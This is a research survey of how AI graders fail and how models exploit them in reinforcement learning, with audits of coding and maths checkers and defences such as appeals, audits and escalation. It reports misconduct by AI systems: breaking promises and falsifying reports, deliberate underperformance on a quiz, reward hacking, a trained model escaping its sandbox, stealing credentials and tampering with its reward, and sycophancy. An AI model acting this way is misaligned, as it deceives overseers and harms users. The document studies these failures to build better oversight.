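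If one copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the other 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sides with users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero. Averages over many tasks use the difference in log-odds instead, because a habit that already appears 95% of the time has little room to increase.

The documents had to say that the grader and users wanted opposite things. In early experiments that described only one party's preference, models assumed that others shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted them. Without a stated conflict, a shift towards the grader's preference would have proved little, because the model might have assumed that users shared it.

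### The grader gap over a training run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots from the reinforcement learning run that produced OpenAI's o3, all taken before any safety training. They tested three coding habits and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European regulation. For this they fine-tuned 36 models per snapshot and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

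On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late snapshots against all three rivals. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so the later snapshots had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The researchers also checked whether later snapshots absorbed the documents better or had more time to recall them during longer reasoning, and concluded that neither explained the rise. The growth was strong on short Python tasks but small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks.

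They then applied the method to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use an editing tool, but it can't finish the programming task without that tool. One set of documents said the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set said the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
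|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late snapshot broke its promise at about the same high rate as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion. Learning that the grader rewards honesty almost stopped the behaviour. In a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, what it had learned about the grader again made a small difference for the early snapshot and a large one for the late snapshot.

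### Checking the measurement

To check the method on models whose motives were already known, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. The version trained to please graders, for instance, had a gap of 81 points when the documents put the grader and users in conflict.

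The version trained to please users gave a less convincing result. On the three other sets of tasks, it sided slightly with the grader on average. The researchers attribute this partly to weak training and partly to the original gpt-oss-120b's existing lean towards the grader. They also can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favours one party. The size of a single gap is therefore harder to interpret than a change in the gap from one version of a model to another. The o3 results rely on such changes.

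Another check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had independently trained to reward hack. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), says this matches Redwood's own view of how strongly each model had taken up hacking.

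These results are the best evidence that beliefs about a grader can drive a model's behaviour, because neither copy was ever rewarded for its choice of coding habit. But the models learned what the grader rewards from the documents, so the experiment measures whether a model will act on such knowledge. It doesn't test how well models can work out a real grader's mistakes themselves.

Agents' beliefs about the verdict also don't fully explain why they cheat, since most of the agents Vaid tested copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

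### Reasoning about grading

Some models write openly about how someone might grade them. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) uses the word metagaming for reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the task's story. The term comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge their characters wouldn't have. One model, for example, wrote about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its code and whether they would catch its workaround.

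Metagaming became more common during the same o3 training run, in tests of both alignment and ability. In the alignment tests, remarks that a task looked like a test of alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples, although the run included no training on such tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because metagaming also rose on a task where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

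In one test, when the model learned that a high score on a quiz would prevent its deployment, it mentioned being evaluated more often as training went on. This increase did not occur in a version where a low score would prevent deployment.

More reasoning about graders did not always mean worse behaviour. In a test that tempted the model to give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, metagaming rose while the rate of misaligned actions ended about where it began. The rate of successful reward hacking OpenAI observed across all training environments also stayed very low. Højmark and colleagues add that a model can reason about its grader and then ignore what the grader wants, so metagaming and reward-seeking are separate.

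Later training reduced both metagaming and misbehavior on one test and increased both on another. On the task about falsifying reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between the end of this run and the released model, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become honest for the intended reasons or had only stopped writing its reasoning down. On the quiz, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

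Reading a model's written reasoning probably misses some cases. In targeted tests by Højmark and colleagues, two o3 snapshots wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. The paper also describes Anthropic's measurements of activity inside its models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Claude Fable 5 represented more hackable and less hackable environments differently, and this difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed its internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

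The Fable 5 result comes closest to showing that a production model learns which situations have a weak grader. The model seems to track both how exploitable an environment is and the grader itself, so the result doesn't clearly separate learning a cue from reasoning about the grader.

### Anthropic's deliberately trained reward-seeker

Anthropic has also tested what happens when a developer does little to prevent reward hacking. It trained a model in the same class as its Opus models on many of its real training environments that were vulnerable to hacks (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*). Anthropic considers this a plausible stand-in for an ordinary training run without the company's usual precautions.

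The model, called Hacker-Opus, went well beyond the hacks available in training. In simulated tests, it escaped from its restricted environment, stole credentials, and attacked internal and outside systems to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function. It also helped a researcher with weapons and ransomware on request.

Stealing an answer key makes sense for an agent that has some idea of how its work will be graded, so it fits reasoning about the grader better than repeating a lucky mistake. But this is weaker evidence than a grader gap, because the test did not compare the model's behaviour under different beliefs about its grader. Helping with weapons has no obvious connection to a score, so training on hackable tasks may have changed more than the model's interest in reward.

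### Models that resist

Many models don't exploit a grader even when they have the opportunity. Wang and colleagues' model never found two planted biases, and Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in 9 of the 21 runs on hard problems to which they had added tricks. Those 9 included every such run with xVerify, a judge that accepted each junk answer on at most 0.4% of problems.

A model that knows how to cheat will not necessarily do so unprompted. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two models fine-tuned on examples of exploits and then tested on 13 new types. When prompted to look for exploits, both Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

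Released models differ just as much. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives agents multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, exploit rates across 13 older models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. The more recent *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released six days earlier, in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

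The tracker's definition of cheating is broader than exploiting a grader's mistakes. Faisal explains that it includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. That agent may have been careless with other people's work without thinking about its own score.

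A nearly eighty-fold spread still makes it hard to argue that reinforcement learning inevitably produces agents that cheat often. AISI, as quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, similarly concludes that cheating in cybersecurity tests depends substantially on the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, and not on capability alone. But a low rate in such tests could mean either that a model has no inclination to cheat or that it behaves well because it suspects someone is checking. The late o3 snapshot shows that the second explanation is possible, because it mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

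### A preference for contested calls

All these experiments concern verdicts that are clearly wrong, or preferences that the researchers invented. None tests whether agents learn to prefer calls on which competent graders disagree.

In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, models ignored a trigger that the grader accepted only half the time, and in Lyu and colleagues' runs, more reliable tricks tended to displace less reliable ones. Both findings suggest that an agent with a dependable loophole would use it rather than gamble on an uncertain verdict. But without one, the payoff condition could still favour gambling on contested questions when honest work rarely succeeds.

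A direct test would have to let the agent choose, for example, which of several claims to defend. Researchers could offer claims on which expert graders split evenly, claims the graders wrongly accept nearly every time, and claims they judge correctly, all equally hard to argue honestly. The researchers could then track how the agent's choices change during training, and whether it abandons the contested claims when a better grader replaces the first. Scoring the result would be harder than in the arithmetic or programming experiments, because a truly contested claim may have no trusted check to show which verdicts were mistakes.

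## Audits and incidents from working systems

Most of the experiments so far used faults that researchers had planted. Graders in everyday use have unintended faults, which auditors look for by comparing the graders' verdicts with a more careful judgment. These audits can show that errors occur and where, but not how often they do harm, which also depends on what the model produces, whether training reinforces it, and what people do with the verdict. Audits also divide error counts by different totals, so similar graders can end up with very different percentages.

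### Mathematics checkers that reject right answers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,000 model answers to questions from four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o labelled each answer right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with human judgments on a sample of 1,000. Over 99% of the answers accepted by three widely used rule-based checkers were right. But the checkers rejected 14% of right answers on average, and as many as 22% on the most difficult set. On general science questions, one of the checkers rejected more than half of the right answers.

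Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, report a much higher figure, 38.5%, but it is a share of only the answers that a common checker rejected. The paper's abstract wrongly presents it as a share of all responses. They had a model answer more than 250,000 problems four times each, then re-examined 226,000 rejected answers. Two AI models agreed that 87,000 of these were right, and a manual review of 200 found only one mistake. If the checker correctly accepted all of the other 775,000 or so answers, its false negative rate is about 10%. If not, the rate is somewhat higher. The two studies roughly agree.

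*Where the Verifier Fails* rewrote 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. For each checker, the table counts only the kinds of rewrite that checker is supposed to handle.

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math text comparison | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Three-stage checker (text, number, algebra) | 87.3% | Crashes on unsimplified answers |
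| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

A full stop or line break after a right answer often made a checker reject it. The last two rows show the same software with different settings, which gave different verdicts on about half of the rewrites. Real models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the percentages don't predict how many real answers each checker would reject.

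The three-stage checker also accepted some wrong answers. It allows a numerical error of 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the right answer is 10,000. It accepted an average of 16% of off-by-one answers, but none when the right answer was below 10,000 and all when it was 10,000 or more.

### Coding tests that err in both directions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. An AI model receives a problem description and the existing code, writes a patch, and passes if the patch satisfies hidden tests. Developers have widely used the results to compare models.

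Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for tests that accept wrong work. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote deliberately incorrect patches for 49 problems, with up to three rounds of attempts. At least one wrong patch passed on 14 problems (about 29%), nine of them in a single round. On R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, Claude made one attempt per task, and a wrong patch passed on 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result. These results measure how often an attacker could find a gap in the tests, and an honest programmer might rarely make mistakes that the same tests miss.

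Rajan also compared the scores of 134 submissions to the benchmark. After adjusting for difficulty, the submissions passed the 14 weak problems 14 percentage points more often than the other 35. Rajan gives a margin of error of about 2 points, but the calculation treats the submissions as independent evidence even though they all attempted the same 49 problems. The gap could partly reflect which problems happened to fall into each group.

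OpenAI looked for the opposite error, tests that reject correct answers. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems it audited, or 82 of 138. OpenAI chose those 138 because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The rate among the other 362 is unknown. It is probably lower for this kind of flaw, because o3 could hardly have solved those problems consistently if their tests rejected most correct answers.

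In 49 of the 82 flawed problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test suite imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem description, so a correct patch failed if it used any other name. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for features that were missing from the description.

A model can pass such tests if it has seen the original solution. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter name from the project's release notes. The tests required that name, but the problem description didn't ask for it. The patch passed the tests, but this was better evidence of the model's memory than of its programming skill.

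A patch can also pass the tests without being good enough to use. METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) to review 296 AI-written patches. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. This estimate allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, because they approved only 68% of human-written patches that the projects had accepted. Some of the rejected AI patches didn't work or broke other code, while others were only badly written. Whether a badly written patch counts as a false positive depends on what the tests are supposed to measure. The agents date from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

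METR found few false negatives. Maintainers also reviewed some patches that had failed the tests and judged a failed patch valid for only 1 of 27 problems. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which selected problems that a strong model often failed. A patch that fails a flawed test can also be wrong for other reasons.

OpenAI's February report recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which turned out to have similar problems. An automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all 731 tasks), while software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classes 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable.

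### AI judges that accept too much

AI judges handle differences in wording better than rule-based checkers, but they accept more wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on the MATH-500 problems in which an AI judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Judges that score work against a rubric can also be too lenient. On science questions, a weak judge wrongly gave credit 19.8% of the time and wrongly withheld it 4.4% of the time, measured against a panel of stronger models. Some models err in the other direction, such as a mathematics reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

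Rajan found the same leniency while trying to repair weak coding tests. An AI model wrote additional tests, and an AI judge read them and decided whether they would catch the wrong patches. Rajan then ran eight of the tests the judge had approved, and six rejected the project's own correct solution. The judge had assessed what the tests appeared to check, without running them.

A single accuracy figure can hide this leniency. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small AI judges on 64,824 answers, with the reference answers available. The best judge was right 89.55% of the time, but that figure doesn't separate false positives from false negatives. One of the two models that supplied the answers solved 95.45% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. A judge that accepted everything would have been right on about 95% of that model's GSM8K answers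 while catching none of its mistakes.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

In Lean, a programming language for writing formal mathematical proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step, so an accepted proof almost certainly establishes the statement as written. But the kernel doesn't check whether the statement means what its author intended.

Small details of the Lean language can change what a formula means. Subtraction between natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore become false, or trivially true, without looking wrong.

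In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, including 398 that a computer could confirm as real defects. Half of the confirmed defects were in one benchmark, ProverBench, whose files declared statements as axioms. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a solver could just cite it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues caution that their counts are not error rates, because many problems appear in several versions, one statement can trigger several warnings, and a warning may be a false alarm.

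The defects can make scores too low. The researchers corrected 20 problems that had confirmed defects and were impossible to prove as written. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Defects can also make scores too high. The AI system Aristotle solved a problem from a database of Paul Erdős's questions by proving a weaker statement than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until Aristotle found an easy proof.

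### Why a measured error rate may not last

An audit measures a grader's error rate on a fixed set of outputs, and that rate can be quite different on harder problems or on the work of a better model. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Variation in Verification* with 15 models, each of which solved problems and judged the others' solutions without a reference answer.

Harder problems led to more false rejections. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, judges rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. Zhou and colleagues found that a judge often solves the problem itself and compares answers, so it may reject a correct answer when its own is wrong. They found this kind of mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how well judges caught incorrect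 answers.

Wrong answers were harder to catch when a stronger model wrote them. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Both models answered the same problems, so the difference came from their answers. Weaker models tended to contradict themselves or make other obvious slips, while stronger ones built a consistent argument on an early mistake.

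A better model may therefore make fewer mistakes while almost as many get past the judge. Suppose a weak model gets 60 of 100 problems wrong and a strong one gets 20 wrong. If the judge catches 68% of the weak model's mistakes and 17% of the strong model's, it misses about 19 from the weak model and 17 from the strong one.

Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than following one model through training. Gupta and Joshi cite more direct evidence from a study that trained a model with a weak judge of medical answers. During training, the share of newly credited rubric items that didn't deserve credit rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a stronger judge.

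Rule-based checkers may also do worse as models improve. Huang and colleagues found that the checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, partly because only those models solved the problems with complicated answers. *TinyV* reports that the share of training problems with at least one wrongly rejected answer rose to about half over a training run. This is weaker evidence that the checker got worse, because the count is cumulative and could not fall.

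Like Lyu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found that a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. They fine-tuned a small AI judge to recognize right answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate on collected answers, but the model in training then learned to fool it. Without fine-tuning, the same judge was less accurate but showed no sign of being fooled, and training with it produced a better model.

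### An accidental case of a fooled judge

Few developers publish what happens when an ordinary training run goes wrong. Jinyan Su did so in April 2026, in *When the Judge Gets Played*. Su was working on models that decline to answer unanswerable questions, and was not looking for reward hacking. The 16 training runs covered four models, each trained with four different mixtures of rewards. One of the rewards came from GPT-4o, which compared the model's answers to HotpotQA questions with reference answers.

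In one run, a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained only on HotpotQA, and its scores barely moved for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, its score on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. The model had never trained on SimpleQA, but GPT-4o graded that test too. None of the other 15 runs behaved this way, and the jump looked more like an exploit than learning.

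At the end of training, Su checked whether the model's answers to 150 SimpleQA questions contained the reference answer. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the responses correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Before training, 8.0% had contained it, so training had not taught the model more facts. Su doesn't explain why the judged score in this sample was so much lower than the 95% on the training chart.

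The judge's mistake was consistent. When Su ran the judge five times on the same responses, at least 95% of them got the same grade every time. The style of the responses had changed, making them longer and full of headings, bold text and bullet points. More than half of the HotpotQA responses included a made-up "Key context" section.

To test whether style alone could affect the judge's grades, Su had GPT-4o and then GPT-5 add this kind of formatting to existing responses without changing the answers. GPT-4o then regraded the responses.

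| Model and questions | Original responses | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Model that fooled the judge, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Untrained model, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Model that fooled the judge, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Formatting raised the untrained model's scores every time. It usually lowered the scores of the model that had fooled the judge slightly, as expected if that model had already learned a style the judge scored highly, but in one test its SimpleQA score rose by 10 points. Su doesn't report checking that the rewritten responses kept the same answers. A stronger model could have corrected some answers while rewriting them, which would also raise the scores.

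Su then replaced the judge's long prompt, which had worked examples and rules for special cases, with a five-line prompt under which the judge checks only whether the two answers mean the same thing. The old prompt also allowed some randomness in the verdict, which Su removed. Su has since trained many more models and has not seen the problem again.

The new prompt may be the reason, but Su did not test this by repeating the original run with each prompt. Chance could also explain it, since 15 of the 16 runs with the old prompt had no such problem. The new judge grades both training and evaluation, so a subtler trick that fooled it could raise both scores without an obvious warning.

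### A misleading reward that reached users

Su caught the error before anyone used the model, but OpenAI did not catch a similar one before releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. It began to withdraw the update three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

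In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believed that this reward, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This explanation fits experiments in which Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated ratings. But it is OpenAI's own diagnosis, and the company did not publish a comparison with the same update trained without the new reward.

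Releasing the update was a second misjudgment. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision. Both the added reward and the user trial relied on people's immediate reactions, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing the reward's effects.

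Agents may also take an interest in the grader itself. METR investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and concluded that the OpenAI agents involved seemed mainly to want to learn how their evaluation calculated scores.

Cases like these become public because someone noticed a problem and chose to describe it. They show that a failure is possible and sometimes how it happened. Nobody knows how many similar failures went unnoticed, so these cases can't establish how often such failures occur.

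### Judging safety research

OpenAI could withdraw its update within days, but a mistake about which safety research to pursue might go unnoticed for years. Developers may soon want AI systems to help make such choices. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton introduced *TASTE*, a test of whether AI models prefer the same safety research proposals as experienced researchers.

The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements, and then revised their scores. The test kept only judgments they reported being highly confident in, which left 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

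With 92 pairs, a judge that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's 60% is only weak evidence of any skill at the task. The gap between Fable 5's score and the human 77% is more credible, though the human figure is an estimate.

The trusted check in TASTE is also a matter of opinion. Nobody carried out both proposals in each pair to see which was more informative, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could occasionally have been right. The test also leaves out pairs on which the researchers had little confidence, so it provides the least evidence about contested calls, where a second opinion would be most useful.

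## Tests of appeals and panels of judges

Appeals by an answer's writer can correct false negatives but not false positives. A writer whose correct answer is rejected has a reason to contest the verdict, while one whose wrong answer is accepted benefits from the mistake and has no reason to report it. Catching a false positive requires either an opponent who loses when the wrong answer wins, as in debate, or an auditor who checks accepted answers without waiting for a complaint.

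During training, developers rather than the model decide which verdicts get a second look, and this choice determines which error rates can fall. Suppose a checker rejects 14% of right answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones. A second grader, whose verdict is final, rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, and the two graders' errors are independent. The last column of the table is for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time.

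| Verdicts the second grader reviews | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J | Share of rewards that are wrong on the hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 1% | 0.85 | 54% |
| Rejections | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.93 | 86% |
| Acceptances | 22.6% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 6% |

Reviewing rejections gives the highest J, which suits problems that the model often solves. On the hard problem, it multiplies undeserved rewards by six. The extra false positives are even more dangerous if the second grader has a weakness that the model can learn to trigger, because that grader reviews every rejected attempt.

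### Rechecking rejected answers

Xu and colleagues built TinyV to recognise right answers to mathematics problems that a rule-based checker has rejected. The checker grades every answer first, and TinyV reviews only the rejections. TinyV is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned for this task on about 159,000 labelled examples.

These second checks matter most early in training. At that stage, the checker found no right answer in about half of the groups of eight attempts, while larger models that regraded the same attempts found none in 35%. So in about 15% of groups, the model had produced an attempt worth learning from but received no training signal.

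Training with TinyV raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%, and that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 57.2% to 60.0%. It added about 6% overhead to training. Most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark the TinyV team built from questions whose answers are hard to check. Scores on it rose by 10.0 points for the first model and 6.4 for the second. The average gains on the other three benchmarks were 0.2 and 1.6 points, although the rule-based checker graded those tests and could have missed some improvements. The team also chose training questions on which the checker had wrongly rejected answers, so TinyV would have fewer errors to correct in an ordinary set.

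Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has reported how often TinyV accepts wrong answers. This matters because Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge for the same purpose, and the model in training learned to fool it. One design in the survey limits this risk by consulting a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning, only when every attempt in a group has failed. Models exploited that grader when it supplied all the reward, but not when it served only as a backup.

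Appeals can also measure a checker's error rate without correcting each verdict. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a small language model recheck some of the rejections, about 10% according to Gupta and Joshi. For example, if the checker accepts 300 of 1,000 answers and the small model finds 7 right answers among 70 sampled rejections, the checker has probably rejected about 70 right answers in all. If the 300 accepted answers are all right, the checker's false negative rate is 70/370, or 19%, and the training algorithm adjusts its updates for that rate.

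Cai and colleagues call this an appeal mechanism. According to the survey, it raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers added false negatives that depended on an answer's format. With the errors of real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. The adjustment assumes that every right answer is equally likely to be rejected, so it failed on Zhu and Kang's incorrect answer keys, even when given the true error rates.

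### Auditing accepted answers

None of these appeals would find a wrong answer that the checker had accepted. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that more data from the same checker wouldn't reveal it either. The same checker could be used in two worlds, one where every accepted answer is right and one where some are wrong. Its verdicts would be the same in both, so training would produce the same answers, rewards and updates. A monitor that relies on this record alone must raise the alarm equally often in both. For the same reason, no correction based on the record can guarantee fewer wrong acceptances without losing right answers.

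The proof assumes that any accepted answer could be wrong and that no one can use mathematics to check it. A monitor that can solve some of the problems does better, but it does so by making a second judgment.

Moya and colleagues tested such a second judgment during training. They trained a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were right.

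In other runs, an auditor revealed whether accepted answers were correct, and the algorithm steered the model away from the wrong ones. This correction was designed not to affect the rise in the acceptance rate, so that correct answers would replace the wrong ones. When the auditor checked every accepted answer, 97.2% of test answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when it checked a random quarter of them.

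Gupta and Joshi count only seven other studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. The conditions here favoured auditing because the auditor never made a mistake and 30% of the examples in the model's preliminary training were wrong answers that the checker accepts, so the audits found plenty of errors from the start. Rare errors are much harder to sample. If one accepted answer in 10,000 is wrong, an audit of 1,000 accepted answers has only about a 10% chance of including a wrong one.

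### Escalating verdicts the judge is unsure of

A judge's own doubt can also trigger a second look. The judge reports its confidence in each verdict, and a stronger judge or a person takes over whenever the confidence falls below a threshold. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose the threshold λ so that the remaining verdicts carry a guarantee:

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

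Here α is the highest disagreement rate the user will tolerate. Jung and colleagues start with a very high threshold and lower it in steps, using cases that people have already judged. At each step they calculate an upper bound on the disagreement rate, and they stop before the bound exceeds α. For example, 20 disagreements in 300 verdicts is a rate of 6.7%, but the upper bound at 90% confidence is about 9%. The procedure can still pick a bad threshold by chance, with a probability the user sets in advance.

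Language models tend to overstate their confidence. Jung and colleagues therefore have the judge imitate five human annotators, using a few examples of each person's choices, and measure how much the five imitations agree.

In a test on pairs of summaries with a target of 90% agreement, the method judged 55.7% of the pairs, left the rest for someone else to judge, and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials. Trusting GPT-4 whenever its confidence was at least 90% covered 89.6% of the pairs but met the target in only 42% of trials. The method's guarantee applies only to cases like those that people judged beforehand, but a model in training keeps changing what the judge sees.

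Escalating only low-confidence verdicts cannot correct a judge's confident mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) counted such mistakes for JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a verdict and a probability for each possible label, but no explanation. The table assumes that verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 are not escalated.

| Test | Verdicts JEV keeps | Errors among them | Share of all JEV's errors |
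|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (which response is better) | 1,130 | 20 | 19% |
| JudgeBench (difficult questions of correctness) | 123 | 7 | 11% |
| HaluEval (whether evidence supports an answer) | 2,491 | 171 | 45% |

Many of the HaluEval errors come from faulty benchmark labels. When a person reviewed 240 answers, the errors attributed to JEV fell from 30 to 10. On the other two tests, escalation would reach more than 80% of JEV's errors.

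JEV was completely certain in 2,332 cases, and it got about 50 of them wrong according to the labels. GPT-6 Astra, the stronger judge, was right or wrong together with JEV in all but two of these cases, so it would have corrected at most two of the errors.

Escalation worked well as a way to save money. With a threshold fixed in advance, JEV passed 31% of 1,610 new pairs to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On 570 pairs from two harder sources, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy, but JEV escalated 74% of the pairs.

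JEV's confidence was a poorer guide when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one. In those cases, 7.9% of its confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was more elaborate. A policy trained under this arrangement could learn to write elaborately and so avoid further review, though Li and colleagues tested only fixed sets of outputs.

The other situation was free-form text with no reference to check it against. On 200 such responses, JEV and two GPT models agreed with the human labels only 53.5% to 56% of the time, but their average confidence was 91% to 96%. Agreement this close to chance means the calls are contested, and graders this confident would settle many of them without escalation.

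### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel doesn't depend on any judge knowing when to doubt itself, but it does depend on the judges making different mistakes. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, then

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The formula comes from survey statistics and gives the number of independent votes whose average would be as noisy as the panel's. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if φ is 0 and as one if φ is 1. The equivalent number of independent votes can't exceed 1/φ, however many judges join the panel.

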